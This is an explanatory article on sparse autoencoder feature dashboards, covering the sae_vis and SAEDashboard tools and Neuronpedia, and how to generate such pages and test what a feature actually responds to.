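# Feature dashboards for sparse autoencoders: sae_vis, SAEDashboard and how to read them

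## What feature dashboards are and where the tools came from

A feature dashboard is a web page about one feature, a pattern in a language model's internal activity that a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), has learned to pick out. The page shows passages of text on which the feature is active, a histogram of how strongly it fires, and the output tokens (words or pieces of words) that it makes more or less likely. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) published SAEs for a small OpenAI model along with feature dashboards. One shows a "President" feature, which makes the first names of presidents more likely.

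Two open-source tools generate these pages. Callum McDougall wrote the first, sae_vis. The second, SAEDashboard, is a fork of it, a copy of the code that other developers have since extended. Readers who only want to browse can go to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dashboards for many models.

The tools are used in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain neural networks by breaking them into components a person can understand. A dashboard gives a researcher a first idea of what a feature responds to, but that idea may be wrong. Bloom warned in early 2024 that the strongest examples on a dashboard can be very misleading.

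### The trouble with single neurons

A language model contains layers of simple units called neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so giving each one a short label doesn't work. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Larger models have the same problem. *NeuronScope* (2026) still starts from the observation that single neurons respond to several distinct concepts, and uses a group of AI agents to separate them.

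One likely cause is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Each neuron therefore takes part in many features. This works as long as only a few features are active at once, because the neurons' activations are then still enough to identify which ones.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time. They explained this with a small calculation. Suppose a model has a single neuron, either on or off, and the text contains four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must split its probability among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the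 neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. The researchers therefore left the model unchanged and decomposed its activations afterwards.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE takes an activation vector x, the list of numbers that some part of the model produces for one token, and rewrites it as a sum:

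x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Here b is a bias, a fixed offset that is the same for every token. Each d_i is a direction of length one in the space of activations, and the index i runs over all the features that the SAE has learned. The number f_i(x) is the activation of feature i, i.e. how strongly that feature is present on this token. (Many authors call features "latents".)

The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes these activations:

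f_i(x) = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)_i

The encoder subtracts a bias b_d from x and multiplies the result by W_e, a matrix of learned weights with one row for each feature. It then adds a second bias, b_e, and applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The subscript i at the end picks out the entry for feature i. The decoder multiplies each direction d_i by its activation and adds the results to the output bias b. The directions are the columns of the decoder's weight matrix, W_d. Bricken and colleagues used the same vector for b and b_d in their SAEs.

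Training penalizes both the squared difference between x and its reconstruction and the sum of the feature activations. The second penalty, called an L1 penalty, pushes most feature activations to zero, which makes the autoencoder sparse. Without sparsity, there would be no way to recover thousands of feature activations from a few hundred numbers. In the run they studied most closely, A/1, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on 8 billion activation vectors to turn the activations of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small each have 24,576 features, 32 times the length of the vectors they decompose. On an average token, between about 12 and 71 of those features fire, depending on the layer.

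The ≈ sign matters because the sum leaves out something that the model uses, and no dashboard displays the missing part. When Bloom replaced GPT-2 Small's activations with an SAE's output, the model's prediction loss rose from about 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, again depending on the layer. One commenter considered an increase of 0.3 substantial, roughly the gap between language models of 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Another replied that the losses can't be compared directly because the test texts and tokenizers differ.

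The features that the SAE does find also come without names. Training uses activations and no list of concepts, so a finished feature consists of some weights and an index number. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single score to measure whether an SAE had worked, but found nothing satisfactory. Somebody therefore has to look at the features, and a standard page for each one saves a great deal of time when there are thousands.

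For a decomposition to be useful, Bricken and colleagues require that a researcher can describe the conditions under which a feature is active, and that the feature's effect on later computation is consistent with that description. A dashboard therefore has two main parts, text examples that show when the feature is active and promoted tokens that show its effect on the model's output. The promoted tokens offer a modest check on the text examples, because the SAE receives no information about the model's output during training. If a feature fires on talk of presidents and also promotes presidents' names, the training procedure did not directly produce that agreement.

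### From Anthropic's interface to sae_vis

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023 with an online interface for browsing all the features from 90 SAEs. For each feature, the interface showed activating examples and effects on the output. A second view showed every feature active on each token of 25 texts. All of these features came from Anthropic's own one-layer model, so researchers working with other models needed their own feature pages.

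McDougall wrote an open reproduction of the interface, and other people were using it by the start of February 2024. Bloom used it to make dashboards for all of the roughly 25,000 features in two layers of GPT-2 Small and for the first 5,000 in a third, and released them for download. By then, inspecting features had become a bottleneck. A week earlier, Bloom had needed 20 hours to train an SAE with 50,000 features, but a new one with 25,000 took three hours. The code that generated the dashboards was barely fast enough, and Bloom wrote that work to make it more efficient was still under way.

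In March 2024 McDougall restructured sae_vis so that it could place several features on one page and give users much more control over the layout. The new version also added interactive charts, in which a line appears on the histogram when the reader hovers over a token. *SAE-VIS* (McDougall, 2024), the official announcement, came out on 31 March and presented two kinds of page. The feature-centric view, modelled on Anthropic's, starts from one feature. The prompt-centric view starts from a text that the user supplies and lists the features that score highest on it by one of several measures.

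### Neuronpedia changes course

Neuronpedia is slightly older than all of this. The site began in the summer of 2023 as a reference work for the neurons of GPT-2 Small (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, soon turned it into a game, with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop, in which players wrote explanations of what neurons respond to. Players contributed more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. Language models assigned the scores, so a high score shows that an explanation did well on an automatic test, not that it was correct. Lin concluded that the game served only one part of one research question.

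Soon after Bloom's release, Lin reported in a comment under Bloom's post that he had uploaded activation data for more than 3,000 features from each of the 12 layers and added the "Anthropic dashboard" for them to Neuronpedia. Lin closed the game in early 2024 and, with Bloom setting the direction, rebuilt the site for interpretability researchers. According to the relaunch announcement of 25 March 2024, the dashboards used sae_vis. Users could also type in new text and see whether a feature fired on it, which they can't do with a saved page. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, paid for the first year.

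### The fork, and who maintains what

A website with tens of thousands of features per model needs to produce dashboards in bulk, but sae_vis grew out of a tool for looking at a few at a time. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, published its own version as *SAEDashboard* (2024). An early README described the code as a "detached fork" and a work in progress. The to-do list in another early copy was mostly about speed, including running on several GPUs and splitting feature generation across parallel jobs. The project still credits McDougall and asks users to cite sae_vis as well.

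SAEDashboard's early README copied sae_vis's version history, which ended at 0.2.17. McDougall's next major revision, 0.3.0, came after the split, so SAEDashboard may lack the functions it introduced. That revision added support for SAEs on attention outputs and for a model that plays the board game Othello. It also displays, when the reader points at a token, how the probability of the correct next token changes if the feature is switched off. SAEDashboard 0.7.3 works with any SAE in the SAELens library and can also display cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that process activations across several layers of a model.

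SAELens, the third tool in this family, is a library for training and working with SAEs, and it also belongs to Decode Research. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) states that SAELens and Neuronpedia are one organisation and names David Chanin as the library's active developer. Outside contributors also work on SAELens, and Neuronpedia reported a surge of them in July 2026.

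McDougall no longer actively maintains sae_vis because he is concentrating on his job, according to a notice at the top of the package page (McDougall, 2024, *SAE Visualizer*). He is still willing to accept other people's changes, and he points users to SAELens, which has a much larger set of tools and uses a fork of his code. The last version on that page is 0.3.3. The package still installs, but anyone starting a new project in 2026 has good reason to begin with SAELens and SAEDashboard.

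### MATS, ARENA and a shared way of working

Many of the people involved know each other through two training programmes. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) places new researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks, with an optional extension. Bloom produced the GPT-2 Small SAEs in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, mentored by Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy. The same cohort produced *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, which applied SAEs to the model's attention layers.

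McDougall was also in MATS, but earlier and with a different project. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), a paper about a single attention head in GPT-2 Small, thanks the summer 2023 programme for funding and mentorship and names Nanda as main supervisor. MATS's page on this work lists McDougall as a fellow. McDougall's announcement of sae_vis does not mention MATS, so this evidence does not support calling the library a MATS product.

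The link to ARENA, a course that teaches engineering skills for AI safety research, is more direct. McDougall founded it, and he has also worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind and, for about six months, at Anthropic. He wrote exercises on superposition and SAEs for the course's third round and had greatly expanded them by October 2024. He released the expanded exercises separately from the rest of the curriculum after talking to Nanda and others in the MATS interpretability streams. Students load existing SAEs with SAELens, look features up on Neuronpedia, and then rebuild the components of a dashboard one by one, so they learn where each number on the page comes from.

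A common workflow emerged in which researchers train or download an SAE, generate dashboards in a familiar layout, and refer colleagues to a particular feature. Neuronpedia made the last step easy by giving every dashboard its own link and letting users collect features in lists or embed them in other pages. In a comment on the sae_vis announcement, a member of DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that the library had "saved us the effort of writing our own". A researcher working on attention SAEs called it super useful, and Neuronpedia's team reported using it extensively.

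These three friendly comments under an announcement show that the library met a real need in at least three places, but not how many people used it or how much time it saved. The Neuronpedia comment hardly came from an outsider, since Bloom was directing Neuronpedia while he was a contact person for sae_vis. More importantly, none of the commenters compared what researchers concluded from dashboards with what the features turned out to do, so the library's popularity is not evidence that those conclusions were correct.

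### The position in late 2026

The number of dashboards has grown greatly. When Lin released Neuronpedia's code in March 2025, its public data covered more than 60 million features and similar objects in 11 models. In January 2026 Chanin and colleagues announced dashboards for over 64 million features from Gemma Scope 2 alone, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs and transcoders for ten Gemma 3 models, though some of the pages were not yet available. Looking at each of these features for one minute, without breaks, would take one person about 120 years. Nearly all of the pages will therefore have had no careful human reader, and their number reflects computing and storage more than how well the features are understood.

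SAE dashboards are now only part of what Neuronpedia offers. Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another as a model produces an answer; Anthropic credits Decode Research with building the Neuronpedia interface for it. Natural language autoencoders translate a model's internal activity into text. The Jacobian lens, which arrived in July 2026, lists concepts that a model is using but not writing down, such as "spiders" when it is asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has. Neuronpedia also keeps adding new SAEs, including sets for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. In November 2026 it returned to its original subject, single neurons, and added 8.6 million of them from nine models, according to the post list on its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

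## Generating a dashboard or finding an existing one

Neuronpedia often already has dashboards for features from published SAEs, and opening one is faster than installing a tool. Researchers need to generate their own dashboards when the SAE is new or private. They may also want to do so when the hosted dashboards use unsuitable text. For example, a dashboard built from general web pages gives little idea of what a feature does on medical notes.

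### Looking a feature up on Neuronpedia

Each feature's address on Neuronpedia consists of the model, the SAE and the feature's index. For example, `gpt2-small/6-res-jb/2507` leads to feature 2507 of Bloom's SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. According to its page, this feature fires on 1.649% of tokens. Nine of the ten tokens it promotes most contain a closing bracket, and runs of exclamation marks are among those it suppresses most. It also has two automatic labels, "proper nouns referring to individuals" from GPT-3.5 Turbo and "mentions of historical figures and their affiliations" from GPT-4o mini. Neither label accounts for the brackets. Perhaps the feature fires on names inside parentheses, where a closing bracket is a likely next token. A reader can start checking that guess on the same page by typing in one sentence with a name in parentheses and one without.

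Neuronpedia now lists the models and SAEs that support live testing. The list is worth checking first, although *SAE Features*, the site's guide to these pages, says live testing is available for every feature. Adding `/api/feature/` after the domain name in a page's URL returns the same data in machine-readable form.

Readers who don't have a feature's index number can search 50 million features and other vectors on Neuronpedia. They can search by the meaning of the labels, or run a text through the model and list the features that activate. The label search misses features with poor labels, so it's sensible to try both.

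For larger jobs, a program can send requests directly to Neuronpedia's API. When the site added Llama 3.3 70B in autumn 2025, the API could return one feature's activations on a new text, or the strongest features on the whole text or on each token. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* gives a limit of four texts per request, each up to 256 tokens. That limit may be out of date, because *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) presents a faster engine that allows the site to raise its limits and host larger models. The bulk exports are better suited to studying thousands of features at once.

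Users can also run a private copy of the whole site, which Lin recommends to people who have trained their own SAEs. The copy starts with an empty database and runs one model at a time, but it offers live testing and steering.

### Choosing a local tool

SAEDashboard is the better default for local work, because it can produce pages in bulk and sae_vis no longer has an active maintainer. sae_vis still makes sense for attention-output and Othello SAEs, which McDougall added support for after the fork. Its documentation also covers the prompt-centric view, while the *SAEDashboard* README explains only how to save feature-centric pages.

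### From a text sample to a finished page

The tool first runs a sample of text through the language model and records the activation vector at the SAE's layer for every token. For Bloom's layer 6 SAE, Neuronpedia used 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The SAE's encoder then turns each token's vector into one activation per feature, written f_i(t) for feature i on token t.

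Bloom's SAE also has 24,576 features, so a full record would contain about 77 billion numbers, or about 155 gigabytes at two bytes each. The tools avoid this by processing the features in batches. A batch of 64 takes about 0.4 gigabytes.

The firing rate, which Neuronpedia labels "density", is the share of tokens on which f_i(t) is above zero. Feature 2507 fires on 1.649% of tokens, or roughly 52,000 in the sample. The histogram groups those positive values by size. It leaves out the zeros because a bar containing 98% of the tokens would make all the others too short to read.

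The tool finds the top activating examples by ranking tokens by f_i(t) and cutting out a passage around each of the highest. These passages can be misleading, so dashboards also include weaker examples. Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to the feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. In their interface, interval 0 contains the strongest examples, and those in interval 5 are about half as strong.

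Activation intervals have equal widths, so they can contain very different numbers of firings, whereas quantiles contain equal numbers. Suppose a feature fires 10,000 times with a maximum activation of 11, and each of eleven intervals contains half as many firings as the one below it. The lowest interval then has about 5,000 firings and the highest has about five. If the page shows five examples from each interval, the reader sees all of the strongest firings but only one in a thousand of the weakest. Eleven quantiles would each contain about 900 firings, and ten of them would fall within the lowest four intervals, so the page would show mostly weak examples. Equal-width intervals let the reader see how a feature changes with activation strength, but not how common each level is. To estimate what share of all firings fits a label, the reader has to weight each interval by the number of firings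 in it.

The maximum also depends on the sample. One unusually strong token stretches every interval, and may leave those just below the top nearly empty.

### Logit weights and correlations

Logit weights estimate how much a feature directly raises or lowers the score, or logit, of each possible next token. For an SAE on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, the basic formula is:

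w_i = d_i W_U

Here d_i is the feature's decoder direction and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to convert its final vector into logits. In GPT-2 Small, d_i has 768 entries and W_U has one column for each of 50,257 tokens, so the result is 50,257 weights. A dashboard lists the highest and lowest weights and usually plots the rest as a second histogram. The weights don't include the feature's effects through later layers.

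Bricken and colleagues needed a longer version because their SAEs decompose neurons rather than the residual stream:

w_i = d_i W_down π L W_U

W_down contains the neurons' output weights. The two matrices in the middle approximate the model's layer norm, which standardizes the vector before the unembedding. π removes the mean and L rescales the entries. The researchers then shifted each feature's weights so that the median was zero, which doesn't change the model's probabilities because it adds the same amount to every logit. They also left out tokens that almost never occur.

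Dashboards may also list the neurons most closely related to a feature. One way to find them is to calculate the Pearson correlation between the feature's activation and each neuron's activation over many tokens. Bricken and colleagues used about 41 million. Another way is to look for the largest entries in d_i. The researchers considered correlation more reliable because, in rare cases, it identified a similar neuron that d_i did not. They suspected this was due to differences in scale between neurons.

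Neuronpedia's "neuron alignment" table uses the entries of d_i. For feature 2023 of another layer 6 SAE for GPT-2 Small, the table lists position 631 first, with a value of 0.06, or 0.5% of the sum of the entries' absolute values. An even spread over 768 positions would give each about 0.13%, so this feature is far from matching a single unit of the model.

The same correlation formula works for pairs of features. Since version 0.2.9, McDougall's sae_vis package has listed correlated features within one SAE and in a second SAE used for comparison. Neuronpedia ranks related features by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions align and needs no text. The two lists can differ because features with similar directions don't always fire on the same tokens.

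### SAEDashboard's GPT-2 Small example

The SAEDashboard README includes a short script that makes pages for the first 256 features of Bloom's layer 6 SAE, about 1% of the total, and saves them in one file, `feature_dashboard.html`. The script loads the model and the SAE, then calls `sae.fold_W_dec_norm()`, which rescales every decoder direction to length one and adjusts the activations to compensate, so that activation strengths are comparable between features.

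| Setting | Value in the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `hook_point` | `blocks.6.hook_resid_pre` | Where to read the model's activations, in this case the residual stream just before block 6 (counting from zero). It has to match the SAE. |
| `features` | 0 to 255 | Which features get a dashboard |
| `minibatch_size_features` | 64 | How many features to process at once, so 256 features take four batches |
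| `minibatch_size_tokens` | 256 | How many tokens to process in each pass through the model |
| `device` | `cuda` | Where to run the computation, in this case an Nvidia graphics card |
| `dtype` | `bfloat16` | The number format, which takes half the memory of standard 32-bit numbers but is less precise |

The two batch sizes affect memory and running time but should not change the dashboard's contents. If the graphics card runs out of memory, they are the first settings to lower. The script won't run as printed because `your_token_dataset` is a placeholder for tokenized text that the user has to supply. The choice of text affects the result more than anything in the table.

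Two lines also need checking against SAELens version 6, which came out on 14 July 2025 according to piwheels' *sae-lens*, a package listing. The README loads the SAE with `sae, _, _ = SAE.from_pretrained(...)`, which discards the last two of three returned values. In version 6 the function returns only the SAE, so the line should begin `sae = SAE.from_pretrained(...)`. The old form should still work but triggers a deprecation warning, according to the SAELens migration guide. Users who need the other two values, the configuration and the feature sparsities, will need to look up the function that returns them in their installed version, because the guide and a Nous Research tutorial give it different names.

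The other line reads the hook point from `sae.cfg.hook_name`. SAELens' *Releases* (2025) includes a fix for notebooks that read a similar setting, `prepend_bos`, from `cfg` instead of `cfg.metadata`. The hook name has probably moved to `cfg.metadata` too. Typing `"blocks.6.hook_resid_pre"` into the configuration avoids the lookup.

SAEDashboard has a separate program, the Neuronpedia runner, that generates dashboards for an entire SAE. The README describes the runner as mainly for internal use, but Neuronpedia publishes a full example command for outsiders, using an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The user first uploads the SAE to the model-sharing site Hugging Face and adds it to a local copy of SAELens. Generation then takes between 30 minutes and a few hours, depending on the hardware and the model. A conversion script prepares the files for a private copy of Neuronpedia, but putting them on the public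 site requires contacting the Neuronpedia team. The instructions include deleting the folder `cached_activations` before each run, because it may contain data from an earlier SAE.

### One feature or one text

The pages described so far are feature-centric, meaning they help the reader work out what a particular feature responds to. A prompt-centric page instead helps the reader find which features are active in a given text. In the version that *SAE-VIS* announced, the reader chooses a token in the text and a metric for ranking the features.

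The two views work well in sequence. Someone who wants to know why GPT-2 Small closed a bracket at a particular point in a sentence could start with the prompt-centric view of that sentence, find feature 2507 near the top of the list, and then open the feature's own page to see where else it fires, which a high rank on one sentence doesn't show. A local prompt-centric page can rank only the features that the user has computed, so with 256 out of 24,576, the most relevant one is probably missing.

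On Neuronpedia, "Search via Inference" and "Search TopK by Token" do the same for all the features of a hosted SAE. The token search also has a density threshold, which helps when features that fire on a lot of text crowd the list.

### Choices that change what the reader sees

The examples, histogram, firing rate and correlations all depend on the text the user picks, while the logit weights depend only on the model and the SAE.

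Neuronpedia's instructions recommend using the dataset the model was trained on. A working feature will look dead if the dataset lacks what it responds to. A sample may also contain too few examples of a rare subject. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' training data, so a sample of 3.1 million tokens would include about 4,000 in Arabic script. A feature that fires on one token in a million would appear about three times, which is too few for a histogram or a set of intervals. In the researchers' SAE A/1, 292 of the 4,096 features fired on fewer than one token in a million, and another 168 never fired in 100 million examples.

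Hosted pages use different numbers of prompts, such as 12,288 for the SAE that contains feature 2023 and 36,864 for a Gemma 2 SAE on Neuronpedia. Larger samples include rarer firings and tend to have a higher maximum activation, which shifts every activation interval. Comparing intervals or top examples between two pages can therefore mislead readers who haven't checked the sample sizes.

A dashboard can leave out the text that makes a feature fire, either because the prompts are short or because the page shows only part of each one. Neuronpedia's pages for the Gemma 2 SAE use 128-token prompts, although the SAE's listed context size is 1,024, so they can't show that a feature depends on something 500 tokens earlier. If the cause of a firing is in the prompt but outside the displayed snippet, the examples can look unrelated, so it is worth switching from "Snippet" to "Full" before deciding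 that a feature makes no sense.

Users also have to decide how to treat special tokens, which mark things like the start of a text or the speaker in a chat. If a feature fires very strongly on the start marker, that token can set the maximum activation and fill the list of top examples. Neuronpedia's token search has a switch to hide the start marker. For chat models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Neuronpedia shows examples from chats separately from other text. Readers can display the chat markers in full or have the site format them as roles and messages. The full display is safer when a feature may be responding to the markers.

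The Neuronpedia runner also has a sparsity threshold, set to 1 in the published command. Such thresholds leave out features based on how often they fire, so a missing page doesn't mean the SAE lacks the feature. The README doesn't explain the scale, so anyone who changes the value should compare the number of pages with the number of features.

### Attention outputs, ablation and cross-layer transcoders

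Later versions of both tools extend the basic page. Attention layers move information between tokens, so for SAEs on attention outputs, version 0.3.0 of sae_vis shows which earlier token contributed most to a feature's activation. Hovering over a token shows the effect of ablating the feature (switching it off) and the token's position in the dataset, which makes it easy to find the full passage. Anthropic's original interface showed ablation effects with coloured underlines, blue where the feature had helped the prediction and red where it had hurt.

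Cross-layer transcoders require more preparation in SAEDashboard. The dashboards show the features of one layer at a time, which the user selects with `clt_layer_idx`. The tool loads the transcoders only from local files and needs the weights, a configuration file and, for some models, the mean and standard deviation of each layer's inputs. The configuration must use TransformerLens's name for the point where the tool reads the activations, which usually differs from the name in the transcoder's own files. For Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia already hosts pages, made from 16,384 prompts, for one set of cross-layer transcoder features.

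## Checking what makes a feature fire

The top activating examples on a dashboard often suggest a meaning within seconds. It takes longer to find out whether that meaning holds for the rest of the feature's activity, and the answer has two parts:

specificity = P(concept is present | feature fires)

sensitivity = P(feature fires | concept is present)

Machine-learning researchers usually call a feature's specificity its precision and its sensitivity its recall. A feature that fires only on poodles has perfect specificity for "dogs" but poor sensitivity, because it misses the other breeds. A feature that fires on all animals has perfect sensitivity but poor specificity.

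### A procedure in four steps

| Step | Error it catches | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down a hypothesis from the top activating examples, and at least one rival | A description that fails even where the feature is strongest | Some top examples lack the concept, or the rival fits them equally well |
| 2. Read examples from the lower activation intervals | A description that fits only the strongest firings | Fewer examples fit as the activation falls |
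| 3. Write new texts that should trigger the feature, and similar ones that should not | Missed cases, or a word or format mistaken for the concept | The feature stays silent when the concept is present, or fires on the wording alone |
| 4. Narrow or drop the description, then test it on fresh text | A description tailored to the texts already tried | It fits the old texts but fails on the new ones |

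The third step requires live testing, on Neuronpedia or on a local copy of the model and SAE.

### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues worked through most of these checks in 2023 for feature A/1/3450 of their one-layer model. The feature fires on Farsi and Urdu as well as Arabic, so "Arabic script" is a better hypothesis than "the Arabic language". Script is also easy to check, because Arabic characters occupy known blocks of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. The researchers scored each token by how much more likely it was in Arabic script than in the data as a whole.

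Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, about 620 times its normal share. It made up 98% of the tokens with activations above 5 but only 25% of those with the weakest activations, which is still about 190 times its normal share.

The feature also missed some Arabic. In a random set of examples, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another feature, A/1/3134, fired on exactly those instances. When the tokenizer split an Arabic character into several tokens, A/1/3450 typically fired only on the last, while A/1/3399 fired on the first. A more accurate description would be "most Arabic script, except some articles and the first parts of split characters". The correlation between the feature's activation and the script score was 0.74 over 40 million tokens.

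Readers can estimate sensitivity from specificity if they know how common the concept is in the same text:

sensitivity = specificity × firing rate / concept frequency

Sensitivity can't exceed 1, so A/1/3450 can fire on at most 0.13% / 0.81, or 0.16%, of tokens. If it fired on 0.1% of tokens, for example, its sensitivity would be about 0.62.

Most concepts have no simple rule like a Unicode block, and the researchers acknowledged choosing features that were easy to analyse. A rule can also be wrong. Their rule for DNA sequences rejected strings with spaces, such as "TGG AGT", and in nearly all the sampled cases where it disagreed with the DNA feature, the text did contain DNA. Reading the disagreements can help show whether the error is in the rule or the feature.

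### How little the top examples cover

If a feature fires on 0.1% of the tokens in a sample of 3 million, it fires 3,000 times. Twenty top examples with one firing each make up only 0.67% of those firings, so even if all twenty fit the description, the feature's specificity could be anywhere between 0.67% and 100%. But if twenty firings drawn at random all fit, the reader could be 95% confident that specificity was at least 86%.

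In 2023 Bricken and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on the top examples, which make many neurons with several meanings appear to have only one. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The scores reflected confidence in the explanation, specificity, and how well the activations and logit weights matched it. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis. Within features, intervals with stronger activations fitted the overall hypothesis better than those with weaker ones.

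This is good evidence that the features were easier to interpret than the neurons, though it comes from one rater and a very small model. It doesn't show what share of a feature's firings fit its description, because every interval counted equally, however many firings it contained.

### Do the weak activations matter?

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the descriptions of four features fit the text that activated them, using roughly 1,000 activations per feature and a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean fit). Scores were high for strong activations and much lower for weak ones. The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature fired most strongly on references to the bridge and more weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. A "transit infrastructure" feature fired weakly on text such as mechanics'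 instructions about which through-holes to use. These four features are not a fair sample, because the researchers picked them for their seemingly straightforward meanings.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's response, objects to naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly. Opus had rated the text at the Golden Gate Bridge feature's median activation as irrelevant to the bridge. From the published graph, the reader estimated by eye that the name fitted fewer than 10% of activations. An alarm that shut down a model whenever its "code error" feature fired would also go off for many things that aren't code errors, and raising the threshold would make it miss some real errors.

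Templeton and colleagues had already offered a reply, that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. A commenter under the response agreed that they matter more but added that the small ones still count, and suggested weighting each firing by its strength:

weighted specificity = Σ_t f(t) c(t) / Σ_t f(t)

Here f(t) is the feature's activation on token t, and c(t) is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. Suppose a feature fires 900 times at strength 1 and 100 times at strength 9, and the description fits a quarter of the weak firings and all of the strong ones. Ordinary specificity is 325 out of 1,000, or 32.5%. Weighted specificity is 1,125 out of 1,800, or 62.5%. Bricken and colleagues had drawn a similar weighted plot for A/1/3450, in which most of the total activation came from Arabic script.

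The weighting makes sense only if a feature's effect grows with its activation. In a one-layer model this is nearly guaranteed, because features act on the logits almost linearly. In deeper models, later layers process the feature's contribution further. Bricken and colleagues cautioned that the link between activation and effect is then a conjecture and "doesn't have a watertight argument". Ablation can measure the effect directly. Until someone has done that, a description should include the range of activations over which it holds, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge, at high activations".

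### Writing texts that should and should not trigger the feature

When two possible triggers always occur together in the sampled examples, new texts are needed to tell which one makes the feature fire. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on a Python function containing the misspelled variable "rihgt", so it might have been responding to typos, Python errors, or typos in code, among other possibilities. It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It did not fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It did fire on division by zero and on invalid function arguments, which contain no typo. The researchers settled on "a broad variety of errors in code", and noted that they had not shown it covered every kind.

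Abstract concepts are more likely to fail this kind of test. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that fire more strongly on step-by-step reasoning than on general web text. They selected the top 100 candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of each candidate's most activating tokens into text without reasoning. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the candidates then fired significantly more strongly. These percentages include small effects. In the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of the candidates showed a large effect, defined as a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

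The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro up to ten attempts to write counterexamples for each of 248 candidates that had passed. Text without reasoning had to raise the activation above half of the feature's previous maximum, while paraphrased reasoning had to keep it below 5%. None of the 248 met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

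SAE training may favour such phrases because a recurring phrase can correspond to a single direction, which the sparsity penalty affects only once. The many ways of reasoning through a problem are spread over many small components, and the penalty tends to push each one to zero. Ma and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified model, but not for full SAE training.

Repeatedly trying to break a description is a strict test, and a feature can fail it even if it tracks reasoning most of the time. The researchers also do not rule out that reasoning is spread across many features. The test is easy to repeat on a small scale. Each text that contains both the concept and its usual wording needs two companion texts, one with the wording alone and one with the concept in different words.

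### When the concept is present but the feature is silent

Sensitivity is harder to measure than specificity because a dashboard contains only texts on which the feature fired. Turner, Jermyn and Batson's *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering* (July 2024) tested the four features from *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how relevant each feature's concept was to 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare in the snippets to yield enough data. The other three features mostly did not fire, even on snippets that clearly contained the concept. The "brain sciences" feature did not fire anywhere in a passage about the growth of nerve fibres, and the "popular tourist attractions" feature did not fire on one about Angkor Wat.

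Turner and colleagues found other features that fired on some of the missed tokens, including one that tended to fire close to the word "brain". As with Arabic script, several features may cover one topic between them. But the researchers couldn't account for every clear instance of a concept by combining features, so the SAE may also have missed part of what the model represents.

The result depends on the written description. If "brain sciences" is broader than what the feature responds to, the feature may fail to fire on a passage only because the description is inaccurate. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by using no description. They collected 15 activating passages for each feature, asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones, and counted how many made the feature fire. They sampled 10,000 features at random from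 a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B and kept 2,061 after removing those with too few examples or with examples that no longer activated the feature when shortened.

Most of the 2,061 features fired on more than half of the new texts. Of the 1,347 whose automatic labels scored at least 0.9, only 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were poorly written, people compared those that had failed to trigger a feature with its real examples, without knowing which was which. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, against 83% of genuine activating texts. Poor writing therefore doesn't seem to explain the failures, but the 6% figure applies only to fairly common features that work on short passages.

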